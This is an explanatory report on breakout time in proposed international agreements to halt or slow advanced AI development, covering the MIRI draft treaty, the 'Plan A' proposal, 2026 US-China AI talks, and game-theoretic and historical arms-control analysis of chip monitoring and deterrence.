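# Breakout time and the stability of arms control for AI

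## What breakout time is and what an AI agreement would limit

Breakout time is the time between deciding to violate an arms-control agreement and gaining the capability it forbids. The term is most familiar from nuclear diplomacy, where it usually means the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. Several research groups have proposed agreements to halt or slow the development of advanced AI. These agreements would also be of little use if a violator could gain the forbidden capability before anyone stopped it.

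Suppose two states, A and B, agree to stop training AI models more capable than the ones they already have. A year later, A moves several thousand undeclared chips into a building that looks like an ordinary warehouse and starts training again. If A needs eighteen months to build a system that gives it a decisive advantage over B, and B takes six months to find the project and another six to shut it down, A fails to get that advantage. A can predict this, so it may never try. But if A needs only five months, it will have the system before B finds the project. B can predict this too, so it has a reason to cheat first or refuse to sign. The figures are invented, and much of the disagreement about AI agreements is about what the real ones would be.

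### Arms control, breakout and rogue actors

Arms control is cooperation between potential enemies to limit weapons or other dangerous capabilities. It does not require much trust. Washington and Moscow capped their long-range nuclear weapons by treaty while aiming them at each other. Disarmament is arms control with a limit of zero, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members must destroy all their chemical weapons. An AI agreement could set a limit of zero for superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) and still let people keep using the AI systems that exist today.

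A breakout can be open or secret. In an open breakout, a state announces that it is leaving the agreement, or expels the inspectors, and then builds as fast as it can. The other parties know at once, but the state can use everything it owns, including the chips it had declared. In a secret breakout, the state stays in the agreement and pretends to comply. It can use only what it has hidden, so the work probably goes more slowly, but the other parties may not find out for months. Inspections help against a secret breakout but do much less about an open one, for which the drafters of an agreement need other tools, such as a long notice period for withdrawal.

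A rogue actor here means the people or organisation that builds the forbidden capability, not an AI system that escapes human control. It may be a party to the agreement that cheats, like state A; a state that never joined and so has no inspectors on its soil; or a non-state group, such as a company that hides its work from its own government.

States outside an agreement matter more than the two-state example suggests. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but did nothing about anyone else, the next closest developer would likely catch up in a couple of years. These are rough estimates of the time needed to reach the level at which the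 leaders stopped. The paper describes the further time needed to get from that level to superintelligence as unclear.

That last uncertainty affects the whole idea of breakout time for AI. In the nuclear case, physics sets the end point, since a bomb needs a certain quantity of material. Nobody has an equivalent figure for AI. The end point could be superintelligence, or it could be an earlier system able to automate AI research, because such a system might quickly reach superintelligence by itself. Two analysts who agree on every fact about the chips in a hidden data centre can therefore give very different breakout times.

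### How developers build an advanced model, and why proposals count chips

Developers create a modern AI model through an automated training process rather than by writing out its behaviour line by line. The process runs a very large amount of data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, a little at a time to improve the results. The largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. Besides data, training requires specialised chips to do the arithmetic, algorithms (the methods for arranging the model and adjusting its weights) and staff who know how to make it all work together.

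Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train or run AI. Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. By the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 (a 4 followed by 24 zeros) FLOP.

Nvidia's H100, the chip that most proposals use as their unit of measurement, can perform very roughly 10^15 operations per second, and a training run might get half of that in practice. At this speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take one chip about sixty years, but a thousand chips could finish it in a little over three weeks. A real cluster would take somewhat longer because it loses time passing data between chips. Even so, a hidden stock of a few thousand chips is a serious matter in a way that a stock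 of five is not.

The other ingredients are much harder to count than chips. Anyone can copy code or trained weights onto a disk, and a researcher can carry an idea across a border. Chips are expensive physical objects, frontier training takes thousands of them, and they come from very few places. MIRI's *Summary* of the same draft agreement points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC relies on machines made only by the Dutch company ASML. Inspectors can therefore track most new supply by watching a handful of companies and factories. This is a large part of why proposals for AI agreements resemble nuclear safeguards, which track uranium and plutonium more closely than they track physicists.

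Counting chips is an indirect way to limit AI capability, however. As methods improve, algorithmic efficiency rises, meaning that developers need less compute to reach a given capability. The same thousand chips may then produce a more capable model next year than this year, so a cheat may be able to do more even if an agreement fixes the amount of compute.

### Two proposals

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues on its Technical Governance Team. MIRI is a US non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress toward superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition, which other states would join later, and form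 an Executive Council that decides unanimously. A technical body under the council would track chips and monitor their use. The parties would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, bring all but small clusters of chips into monitored facilities, and restrict research that makes dangerous AI easier to build. The United States and China would also keep using their own intelligence services to check on each other, which seems realistic given how little they trust one another. If anyone tried to build superintelligence anyway, MIRI lists sanctions and asset restrictions as responses and, if these fail, narrow cyber or military operations against the facilities involved.

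Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ceiling low, at 10^24 FLOP, because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins. By MIRI's count, developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times that amount by 2025, beginning with GPT-4. A state that secretly exceeded the ceiling once would thus have broken the agreement without having built anything new. This leaves a margin between the first violation and the forbidden capability, during which the other parties can react. The size of the margin is hard to estimate, and better algorithms reduce it. Scher and colleagues expect that a model trained at the ceiling when the agreement takes effect could be much more capable than one trained at that scale in 2025.

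They acknowledge that the agreement would forgo some benefits of AI, give up the American lead, burden industry and expose some sensitive information to foreign inspectors. They believe it would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it at the time of writing, but that technical progress could weaken it. They see no political will for it yet.

The second proposal would allow more AI progress and is meant to keep it under joint control. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo and best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, released *AI 2040*, its "Plan A", in July 2026. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. It is a year-by-year story in which the US government decides wisely, other governments pursue their own interests, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

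Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the material, describes the mechanism. The United States and China first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then locate existing chips (the post estimates that 98.5% could be found) and move them into licensed data centres that each side can audit. Companies continue training models there, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable as the most gifted humans, and use those systems to work out how to make more powerful AI safe. The post argues that China would agree partly because it is behind, so an enforced tie would be an improvement.

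The two proposals define a violation differently. Under the MIRI draft, any large new training run is suspicious, because there should be hardly any. Under Plan A, large training runs are routine, and inspectors must establish that each one stays below the current ceiling. Plan A also leaves both countries with far more working chips and with staff who stay in practice. This makes the agreement easier to tolerate, but a state that openly withdrew would probably have a shorter breakout time.

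Readers of Plan A disagree about whether controlling data centres is enough. One commenter under AI Futures Project's announcement argues that researchers who remain free to publish will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another thinks this unlikely, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. A third points out that the plan does try to slow work on algorithms. None of them cites a supporting study. If the first commenter is right, a rogue actor would hardly need hidden chips, and an agreement based on counting chips would fail however well inspectors did their job.

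### Where diplomacy stands

No treaty limits how capable an AI system a state may build, but the United States and China have started a dialogue on AI. They held the first round in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced what they had agreed in short, nearly identical texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The governments will exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November ("by" November in the American version) and set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

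The American text calls this a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about the systems that the MIRI draft would forbid.

An incident channel could still be useful. If AI agents from one country broke into infrastructure in the other, the first government could use the channel to explain that it had not ordered an attack. But in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks what would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the line. The September texts specify neither. They also contain no limit on AI development, no means of verification and no penalty, so there is not yet anything for a state to break out of.

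Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that the two countries would adopt "joint guardrails". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he did not say what the guardrails would be, how they would apply or when negotiations would start.

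Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was a little more specific, describing an understanding that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be difficult in any case because the understanding concerns how armed forces use AI. A commander could take the human out of the process in an afternoon without building anything an inspector might find.

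The United States and China are still competing over the chips that an agreement would have them count together. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, and Beijing objected. Bessent maintains that the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. That view is hard to reconcile with Plan A, which would force the two countries to stay level.

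The governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, again within the trade consultations, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news group UDN. Bessent had said earlier in the month that he expected the two sides to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release. These plans resemble the early steps in MIRI's account of how states might reach its agreement. In that account, states begin with limited information sharing and channels between officials, and move to verifiable limits on training only later. In The Straits Times's preview of the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

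## Why rivals keep or break an arms-control agreement

According to Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), states have made about 225 arms-control agreements since 1713 and fought almost as many wars. That is few agreements, given what arms races cost. If two rivals each build a hundred warships, neither gains on the other, and both could have saved the money they spent by agreeing to build none.

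### Cooperation without trust

The most widely used definition of arms control comes from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*. Officials at the time mostly described total disarmament as the goal and smaller agreements as steps toward it. Schelling and Halperin started instead from the interests that enemies share. They wrote that the military relationship with potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control*, 2009). The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to avoid an unintended nuclear war, to limit the damage if one came, and to spend less on preparing for it. An agreement could serve these aims and still leave both sides heavily armed.

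Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, argued that this common interest does not depend on good faith. He thought two governments might find it hard to reach a real understanding until both admitted that they distrusted each other. In his view, an agreement holds mainly because each side expects that if it stops holding back, the other will too. His example was nuclear testing, which Washington and Moscow had both stopped for some time without a signed agreement or any right to inspect. Each was giving up the chance to develop better weapons, and each would probably resume testing if the other did.

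Schelling also warned that cheating matters more when both sides have few weapons. Fifty hidden missiles change little if each side has a thousand, but they could decide a war if each has promised to have none. A ban on superintelligence also sets the limit at zero, which is the more difficult case because one successful violation might be decisive.

Governments sometimes negotiate for reasons other than those Schelling and Halperin gave. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes agreements that seek stability from those that seek disarmament or an advantage over the other side, and argues that the Nixon administration pursued several of these aims at once in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Schelling himself had more than one aim. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on his influence, describes a memo he sent to President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis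 of 1961, recommending plans to use a few nuclear weapons to show resolve. This would have deliberately raised the risk that arms control was meant to lower. A government that wants a calmer rivalry may also want to frighten its rival, so its signature alone is weak evidence that it will comply.

### The decision to cheat

Game theory gives a simple way to work out when a state will comply. Suppose two states have agreed to pause AI development, and each must choose between complying and secretly continuing. There are four possible outcomes for each state, and a number called a payoff represents how much it values each one. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses these payoffs:

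| | The other state complies | The other state cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A state that complies gets | C = 2.5 | S = 0.6 |
| A state that cheats gets | T = 3.2 | R = 1.0 |

T is the payoff for cheating without any response, C for an agreement that both sides keep, R for an open race, and S for complying while the other side gets away with cheating. The order of these payoffs matters most. T is better than C, C is better than R, and R is better than S.

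Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that surviving is worth 1 to each state and strategic control over the outcome is worth another 4. The two states split that control equally unless one of them breaks out. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one continues and 40% if both do. Continuing subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. C, the payoff to each state when both pause, is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. T, the payoff to a state that continues while the other pauses, is 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. These values are illustrative, and Gan acknowledges that there is no evidence to guide the choice of values for survival and control.

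Without monitoring, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by cheating whatever the other does. A state that cheats gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other complies, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other cheats. Both therefore cheat and get 1.0, although both could have had 2.5 by complying.

Monitoring can change the result. Let p be the probability that the other side finds the violation and responds while a response can still help. The response here is to restart its own AI programme, so the cheater ends up in a race and gets R. With probability 1 − p, no response comes in time and the cheater gets T. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

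C ≥ p × R + (1 − p) × T

which rearranges to

p ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

With Gan's payoffs, this is 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%. The figure is low because a state gains only 0.7 if its cheating succeeds but loses 1.5 if it fails.

Once the chance of catching a cheat, p, reaches 32%, a state no longer gains on average by cheating. That does not by itself make the agreement safe, because a state that cheats anyway, perhaps because its leaders want control more than anyone realised, still has a 68% chance of succeeding. A government that will tolerate no more than a 10% chance of successful cheating needs p to be at least 90%, whatever the payoffs are. How high p can go depends heavily on the response window, since inspectors will find more hidden projects in a year than in a month.

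Changing one payoff at a time shows what raises or lowers the bar:

| Change | T | C | R | p needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's payoffs | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 32% |
| Successful cheating is worth much more | 6.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 70% |
| The agreement is worth more | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 9% |
| The agreement is worth less | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 77% |
| A race is less harmful | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 58% |

In practice, the payoffs tend to change together. If strategic control is worth 8 instead of 4, Gan's formulas raise T, C and R, and the required p rises from 32% to 50%. The required p may also differ between the two sides. If the leading state would win 55% of the control in a race, the follower gets less out of both the agreement and the race, while a successful breakout is worth as much as before. The required p then rises from 32% to 38% for the follower and falls to 25% for the leader. Monitoring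 has to be good enough to deter whichever side finds cheating more tempting.

Beliefs about the danger of AI have an even larger effect. Suppose a government thinks continuing alone carries a 40% chance of catastrophe instead of 20%. T then falls to 2.2, less than C, so the government would not cheat even if it were certain to get away with it. A government that shared MIRI's view of superintelligence would be in this position. It would want inspectors mainly because other governments might not share that view.

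### What else an agreement needs

A state will sign an agreement only if it prefers the agreement to having none. In Gan's example, mutual compliance is worth 1.5 more to each side than a race, so each would accept inspection costs and other burdens totaling up to 1.5.

The threatened response also has to be credible. A state that finds a violation must prefer restarting its programme to staying paused, which is why R has to be higher than S. With Gan's payoffs, restarting recovers strategic control worth 1.2 and loses 0.8 to development costs and added risk. But Gan also considers a scenario in which a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. The leader would then rather let the follower cheat than join the race. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it until about six months of safety research have made racing less deadly. A government that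 thinks racing is close to suicidal therefore has the strongest reason to sign an agreement, but the least convincing threat to start racing if someone breaks it. It would need some other response, such as the sanctions or sabotage on MIRI's list.

Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters violators only if they expect the consequences to outweigh the gains. Some critics doubt that democracies will impose any consequences. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington usually avoids confronting violators because it wants to protect the negotiating process. That charge is sweeping, but deterrence could fail even if governments acted on some violations. If inspectors find 60% of violations in time and their government acts on half of those, p is 30%, which is just too low in Gan's example.

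Repeated dealings can support restraint without any inspectors. Suppose the two states face the same choice every year, both comply until one of them cheats, and then both race for good. Let d be how much a state values next year's payoff relative to this year's. Complying forever is worth C / (1 − d). Cheating is worth T this year and R in every later year, or T + dR / (1 − d) in total. Complying is at least as good when

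d ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

This is the same threshold as before, but it applies to patience instead of detection. A state that values next year at more than 32% of this year would comply. This works only if the state will still need the other side's cooperation next year. A state that gains a decisive advantage won't need it, and in Gan's game nobody can reverse a late breakout. Repetition is therefore more useful against small violations, such as declaring some chips late, than against a serious attempt to build superintelligence.

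Stakes outside the agreement, such as trade, can help in either case. If a discovered cheater would also lose 1.0 in trade, the required p in Gan's example falls from 32% to 22%.

Even with all this in place, both states may still race. If each expects the other to cheat, complying risks the worst outcome, so both do better by cheating. Gan proves that states could keep an agreement under the right conditions, but mutual racing is still an equilibrium, meaning that neither state could do better by changing course alone.

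Better monitoring makes it easier for a state to comply when it distrusts its rival. With Gan's payoffs and a p of exactly 32%, any doubt that the rival will comply makes cheating the better choice. With a p of 40%, a state should comply only if it thinks the rival is at least 57% likely to comply. With a p of 60%, that threshold falls to 21%.

These figures fit Vaynman's argument that enemies sign agreements with intrusive inspections when something, often political upheaval in the rival country, makes them less certain that the other side would cheat. A state need only go from being nearly sure of bad faith to being unsure, because an agreement with strong monitoring is then worth the risk. At a meeting with President Reagan in September 1987, his advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces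 (INF) Treaty that December, and Vaynman thinks this uncertainty probably helped. By the arithmetic above, a government whose confidence rose from 10% to 50% would comply with an agreement if p was 60%, but not if p was 40%.

### When power is about to shift

So far this section has assumed that the payoffs stay fixed while the two sides decide. Bargains are harder to make when one side expects the other to become much stronger, because the other side may no longer want to keep its promises once it is stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and the work of James Fearon and Robert Powell is central to it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) credit Fearon's 1995 article with the classic statement of the underlying puzzle of why states fight when a negotiated deal would give them the same result with fewer losses. They credit Powell with showing that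 the cost of arming, and the shifts in power that follow it, can explain both arms races and wars to prevent them.

In an invented example, a declining state and a rising state are dividing something worth 100 this year and another 100 next year. If they fight now, the declining state has a 60% chance of winning all 200, and each side loses 10 whoever wins. Fighting is therefore worth 110 on average to the declining state and 70 to the rising one. Both would do better with a peaceful split of 115 and 85.

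But the rising state can hand over at most 100 this year, so it would have to promise another 15 next year. By then, the declining state's chance of winning a war will have fallen to 10%. A war over the remaining 100 would gain it nothing after costs, so it will have to accept whatever the rising state offers. The rising state will then have no reason to hand over the 15. Both sides know this, so the declining state fights now, even though neither side has misunderstood anything.

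In an AI agreement, the shift in power might come from a secret breakout, or from the growing stock of chips that each country could turn to forbidden work if it withdrew. Gan points out that this growth is harder to see than the shifts Powell describes, because the gap between the two countries' best models stays the same throughout the pause. A leading state may prefer to race now, while it is still ahead, if it expects that its rival will be able to break out quickly three years from now.

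An arms-control agreement can solve part of this problem. The rising state in the example becomes stronger whatever it promises, but a state that has agreed not to arm becomes stronger only if it breaks the agreement, which the other side can try to detect. If detection is good enough, the promise not to arm becomes credible. However, inspectors may also see things other than violations.

### What inspectors see

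Schelling argued in 1960 that each superpower might build fewer missiles if it knew how many the other had, but that the methods for finding out could reveal more than the other side could tolerate. This problem is central to Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is rare.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may secretly arm, and the other can respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or building up its own forces. Alternatively, the first state can agree not to arm in return for better terms on the issues they dispute. Monitoring must be thorough enough to deter the first state from cheating, but it must not reveal so much about that state's defences that the inspecting state would rather use the information against it. The states can make a deal if some level of inspection meets both requirements, but not if the first requires more access than the second allows. Coe and Vaynman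 show in an appendix that their main results still hold when both states can arm.

An agreement needs more monitoring when a state could arm quickly or when succeeding in arming would make a large difference. Coe and Vaynman note, much as Schelling did, that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero. Inspectors also need more access when the forbidden activity is small or resembles civilian work. Access is more dangerous to the inspected state when that state keeps other secrets in the same places.

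Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work. But he also lived in them, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes was also in charge of his personal security, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Recordings of his meetings show officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Many American officials took the obstruction as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

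Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count the hulls. A factory that made airliners, however, could soon switch to bombers. Checking a limit on aircraft would have required inspectors, and Britain did not want them. Its stocks of war material were so low that the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". If inspectors had exposed the shortage, France would have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

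Cold War evidence shows that the balance between reassurance and secrecy can change. Negotiations for a freeze on nuclear forces failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded a few years later, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos from space. The INF missiles were harder to check because they moved on launchers. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The final treaty allowed much narrower access. American officials devised a sensor for the exit of a Soviet missile plant that could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of the others.

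Coe and Vaynman say the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the arms races, not how much of the spending resulted from governments' fear of inspections. They chose cases that differed from each other, which is reasonable but does not show how often that fear is decisive elsewhere. They also rely on what officials said about the risks of inspection, and officials who oppose an agreement for other reasons have an incentive to cite secrecy. Soviet records are thinner than American ones. By their own account, Soviet leaders accepted inspections in the 1980s largely because they had concluded that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. But the United States had also narrowed its demands by then, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

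The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University instead concludes from its database of 128 agreements that domestic politics is the binding constraint, in particular whether anyone at home is willing to accept the burdens of keeping an agreement. Coe and Vaynman anticipated this objection, arguing that domestic opponents are hard to win over because governments cannot safely accept the inspections that would reassure those opponents. Both explanations could be right, since a database of agreements is better evidence about why some last than about why so many are never made.

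Their criteria give a mixed picture for AI. Large data centres are relatively few, like nuclear reactors, and private companies own many of them. However, the chips that train a forbidden model also do ordinary commercial work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that states want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. The same data centre may also hold valuable trained weights, trade secrets and models that the armed forces use. A device that confirmed the size of a training run without revealing anything else would do for AI what the factory sensor did for missiles. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral third-party inspector, but both sides would have to trust it to report violations and keep spies out, and spies infiltrated the inspections in Iraq.

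They argue from their model that if inspection revealed nothing of military value, two states could always make a deal, even if one could arm very fast and the other could respond only slowly. This seems to contradict the concern with breakout time. But monitoring could then be perfect, so a state that discovered a violation would be no worse off than it would have been without the agreement. It would see at once that its rival was arming, and would respond no more slowly than before. Until then, both sides would have saved the cost of an arms race.

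This argument holds only if monitoring finds a violation immediately and complying has not made the honest state slower to respond. No one can promise immediate detection when a covert project may be running on hidden chips. And a country that had halted its AI projects, moved its researchers to other work and placed its chips under joint control might need months to restart.

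## How a short breakout time undermines an agreement

In Gan's example, a cheater gains on average unless the chance that inspectors detect the cheating in time is at least 32%. A short breakout time lowers that chance because it gives inspectors less time.

### The timing condition

An agreement protects a state from a cheat only if

detection delay + response delay < breakout time.

The detection delay runs from the start of the violation until the other parties have a finding they are willing to act on. If a satellite photographs a suspicious building in March and analysts are still arguing about it in June, the detection delay is at least three months. The response delay runs from that finding until the countermeasure takes effect. According to Gan, when the US government assessed in 1989 how to verify the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, it distinguished between collecting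 information, judging whether the cheating was strategically significant, and having countermeasures in time.

The response window is the breakout time minus the response delay. In this report's opening example, state A needed eighteen months to build its system and state B needed six months to shut the project down, so B had a twelve-month window to find it. If A needs only five months, B has no window, because it would be a month late even if it discovered the project on the first day. Hiring more inspectors would not help; B would have to respond faster or slow A down. Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed for a breakout time of about a year for similar reasons.

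Gan adds that a fixed end date limits the danger during a pause. If the pause has four months left and a cheating state needs nine months to break out, the honest state will restart its own programme before the cheating state succeeds.

### From time to incentive

A government cannot know in advance how long its inspectors will take to find a hidden project. Gan therefore treats findings as random events that arrive at an average rate of m per month while the violation continues. The chance that inspectors find nothing in w months is e^(−mw), where e is about 2.718. The chance that they find the violation within a response window of w months is therefore

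p = 1 − e^(−mw).

Suppose m is 0.0319, the lowest rate that deters cheating in Gan's example when the window is twelve months. Inspectors then need about 31 months on average to find a project. The table keeps the payoffs from the previous section, in which complying is worth 2.5, successful cheating 3.2 and a race 1.0. The third column shows the average payoff from cheating, and the last shows the lowest m that would deter it.

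| Response window | Chance of a finding in time | Average payoff from cheating | m needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 32% | 2.5 | 0.032 |
| 6 months | 17% | 2.8 | 0.064 |
| 3 months | 9% | 3.0 | 0.128 |
| 1 month | 3% | 3.1 | 0.383 |

With a three-month window, the same inspectors with the same budget have only a 9% chance of finding the project in time, and cheating is worth about 3.0, compared with 2.5 for complying.

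Better monitoring can make up for a shorter window, but the required m is inversely proportional to the window, so a window one quarter as long requires four times the monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement is worth 1.5 to each state before monitoring costs, which are 27 times m. At a three-month window, deterrence would cost each state about 3.4, so both would rather race. Neither would pay for enough monitoring if the window were shorter than about 6.9 months. Gan chose the cost figure for illustration, so the 6.9 months is not an estimate for a real treaty.

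For a government to have a 90% chance of catching a cheat in time, its inspectors must find a project within an average of about five months if the window is twelve months, and about forty days if it is three months.

The formula assumes that a finding is equally likely in every month of the violation, but inspections may follow a schedule. Suppose inspectors visit every site once every six months and never miss a violation. If the response window is also six months, they catch every violator. If it is three months, they catch half of those who start on a random date, but a violator who knows the schedule can start the day after a visit and finish safely. Unannounced visits are therefore more valuable when breakout is fast.

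### How governments would react

This section has so far assumed that the honest state only waits for its inspectors. A state that knew it had only a few months to respond to a violation would probably prepare in advance, and its preparations would worry its rival.

Suppose two states each need twelve months to break out and six months to restart their programmes after finding that the other has violated the agreement. Each has a response window of six months. State A then keeps a research team together and a data centre on standby, which cuts its restart time to two months and its breakout time to eight. State B still needs six months to restart, so it now has only two months to detect A's breakout, while A has ten months to detect B's.

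B can restore the balance by making the same preparations. Both states would then have a breakout time of eight months and a response delay of two, so the window would again be six months. But preparation may speed up a breakout more than a response, because ministers and allies must also agree on how to respond. If both states cut their breakout time to six months but their response delay only to four, each would have a two-month window, and the preparations they made as a hedge against cheating would have made cheating easier.

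Schelling saw the same difficulty in the start of the First World War. Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026), a blog post of extracts from his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, includes his account of how countries could use railway timetables to bring an army to the border in a few days. A country took the same steps to prepare for war as it would to start one, so its enemy could not tell defence from attack. Russia could mobilise fully and alarm Germany, or mobilise only against Austria and leave itself exposed, because it could not convert a partial mobilisation into a full one. A standby team with thousands of chips would be similarly ambiguous, because it could be there either to respond to a violation or to commit one.

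False alarms are more dangerous when there is little time to check them. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance in any year that the rival is cheating, and that the monitoring system raises an alarm in 90% of years with cheating and 10% of years without it. Even with this fairly good system, only 32% of alarms would be correct. A government with a year to respond can ask for access to the site and wait for the answer, but a government with a month may have to decide how to respond based on the alarm alone.

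Gan leaves false findings out of the model, but the same payoffs can be used to estimate roughly when a government should restart after an alarm. If the alarm is real, restarting is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6, a gain of 0.4. If it is false, restarting turns an agreement worth 2.5 into a race worth 1.0, a loss of 1.5, assuming that the innocent rival restarts too. The government should therefore restart only if it is at least 79% sure that the alarm is real. If it is less sure, it would wait, and a real cheat would have time to finish. But a government that saw losing as a disaster, worth −5 instead of 0.6, should abandon the agreement and restart once it was 20% sure, even though the alarm would probably be false.

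Schelling described this choice for missiles that had to be launched within fifteen minutes of a warning. A government could launch at once and risk starting a war by mistake, or it could wait and risk losing the missiles. He preferred weapons that could survive an attack, because their owner would have time to check whether the warning was real. He also conceded that some instability might make governments more careful, just as passengers sit more quietly in a canoe than in a rowboat. That may be true, but it would be a poor basis for a treaty.

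A government that doubts it could respond in time may also consider attacking first. It would target the rival's capacity to break out, even though the agreement might permit that capacity. In the extracts on Isegoria, Schelling points out that a state could destroy another's nuclear facilities without nuclear weapons, perhaps with only ordinary explosives, commandos or saboteurs. Coe and Vaynman's argument about secrecy implies that inspection reports could help an attacker choose its targets.

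Hidden stocks add to the pressure because, as Schelling warned, they matter more when the permitted level is close to zero. Hudson Institute's *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues*, written when the world had almost 50,000 nuclear weapons, warned that a ban would not eliminate them all and would give an extraordinary advantage to whoever kept some. Even if inspectors could account for 99% of a stockpile that size, about 500 weapons would still be missing.

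Hidden material has a similar effect because it shortens the time needed to build a weapon. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, remarked that he could fit enough plutonium for a bomb in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. He thought only the fear of a whistle-blower could put such concealment in doubt.

### Schelling on total disarmament

Schelling had been thinking about these problems for almost fifty years by then. In "The Stability of Total Disarmament", a study from the early 1960s, and a 1962 article in *Foreign Affairs*, he argued that countries would still be able to make war after disarming, because they could rearm. He thought stability depended on whether their abilities to rearm were in balance. A lasting agreement had to ensure that a country could fall a little behind in a new arms race without losing everything, and could respond to unclear evidence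 without rushing.

Schelling writes in *Arms and Influence* that, by the standards of 1944, the United States was close to total disarmament when the Second World War began. Almost none of the munitions its forces later used existed in September 1939. The lack of weapons slowed American participation but did not prevent it. If two countries gave up nuclear weapons and then went to war, Schelling expected each to race to build them again. The country that thought it could finish first, whether by months or by days, would expect to dominate the other.

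Many disarmament plans of the period relied on an international force to stop countries from rearming. Schelling thought the force's hardest task would be stopping a major power. Few governments would believe that the force would use nuclear weapons against a country that had only started to rebuild its own.

The former American officials Henry Kissinger, George Shultz, William Perry and Sam Nunn revived the subject in 2007 by calling for a world without nuclear weapons. President Obama adopted the goal in a speech in Prague two years later. Schelling supported large reductions but complained that hardly anyone had asked why zero would be safer than a small number.

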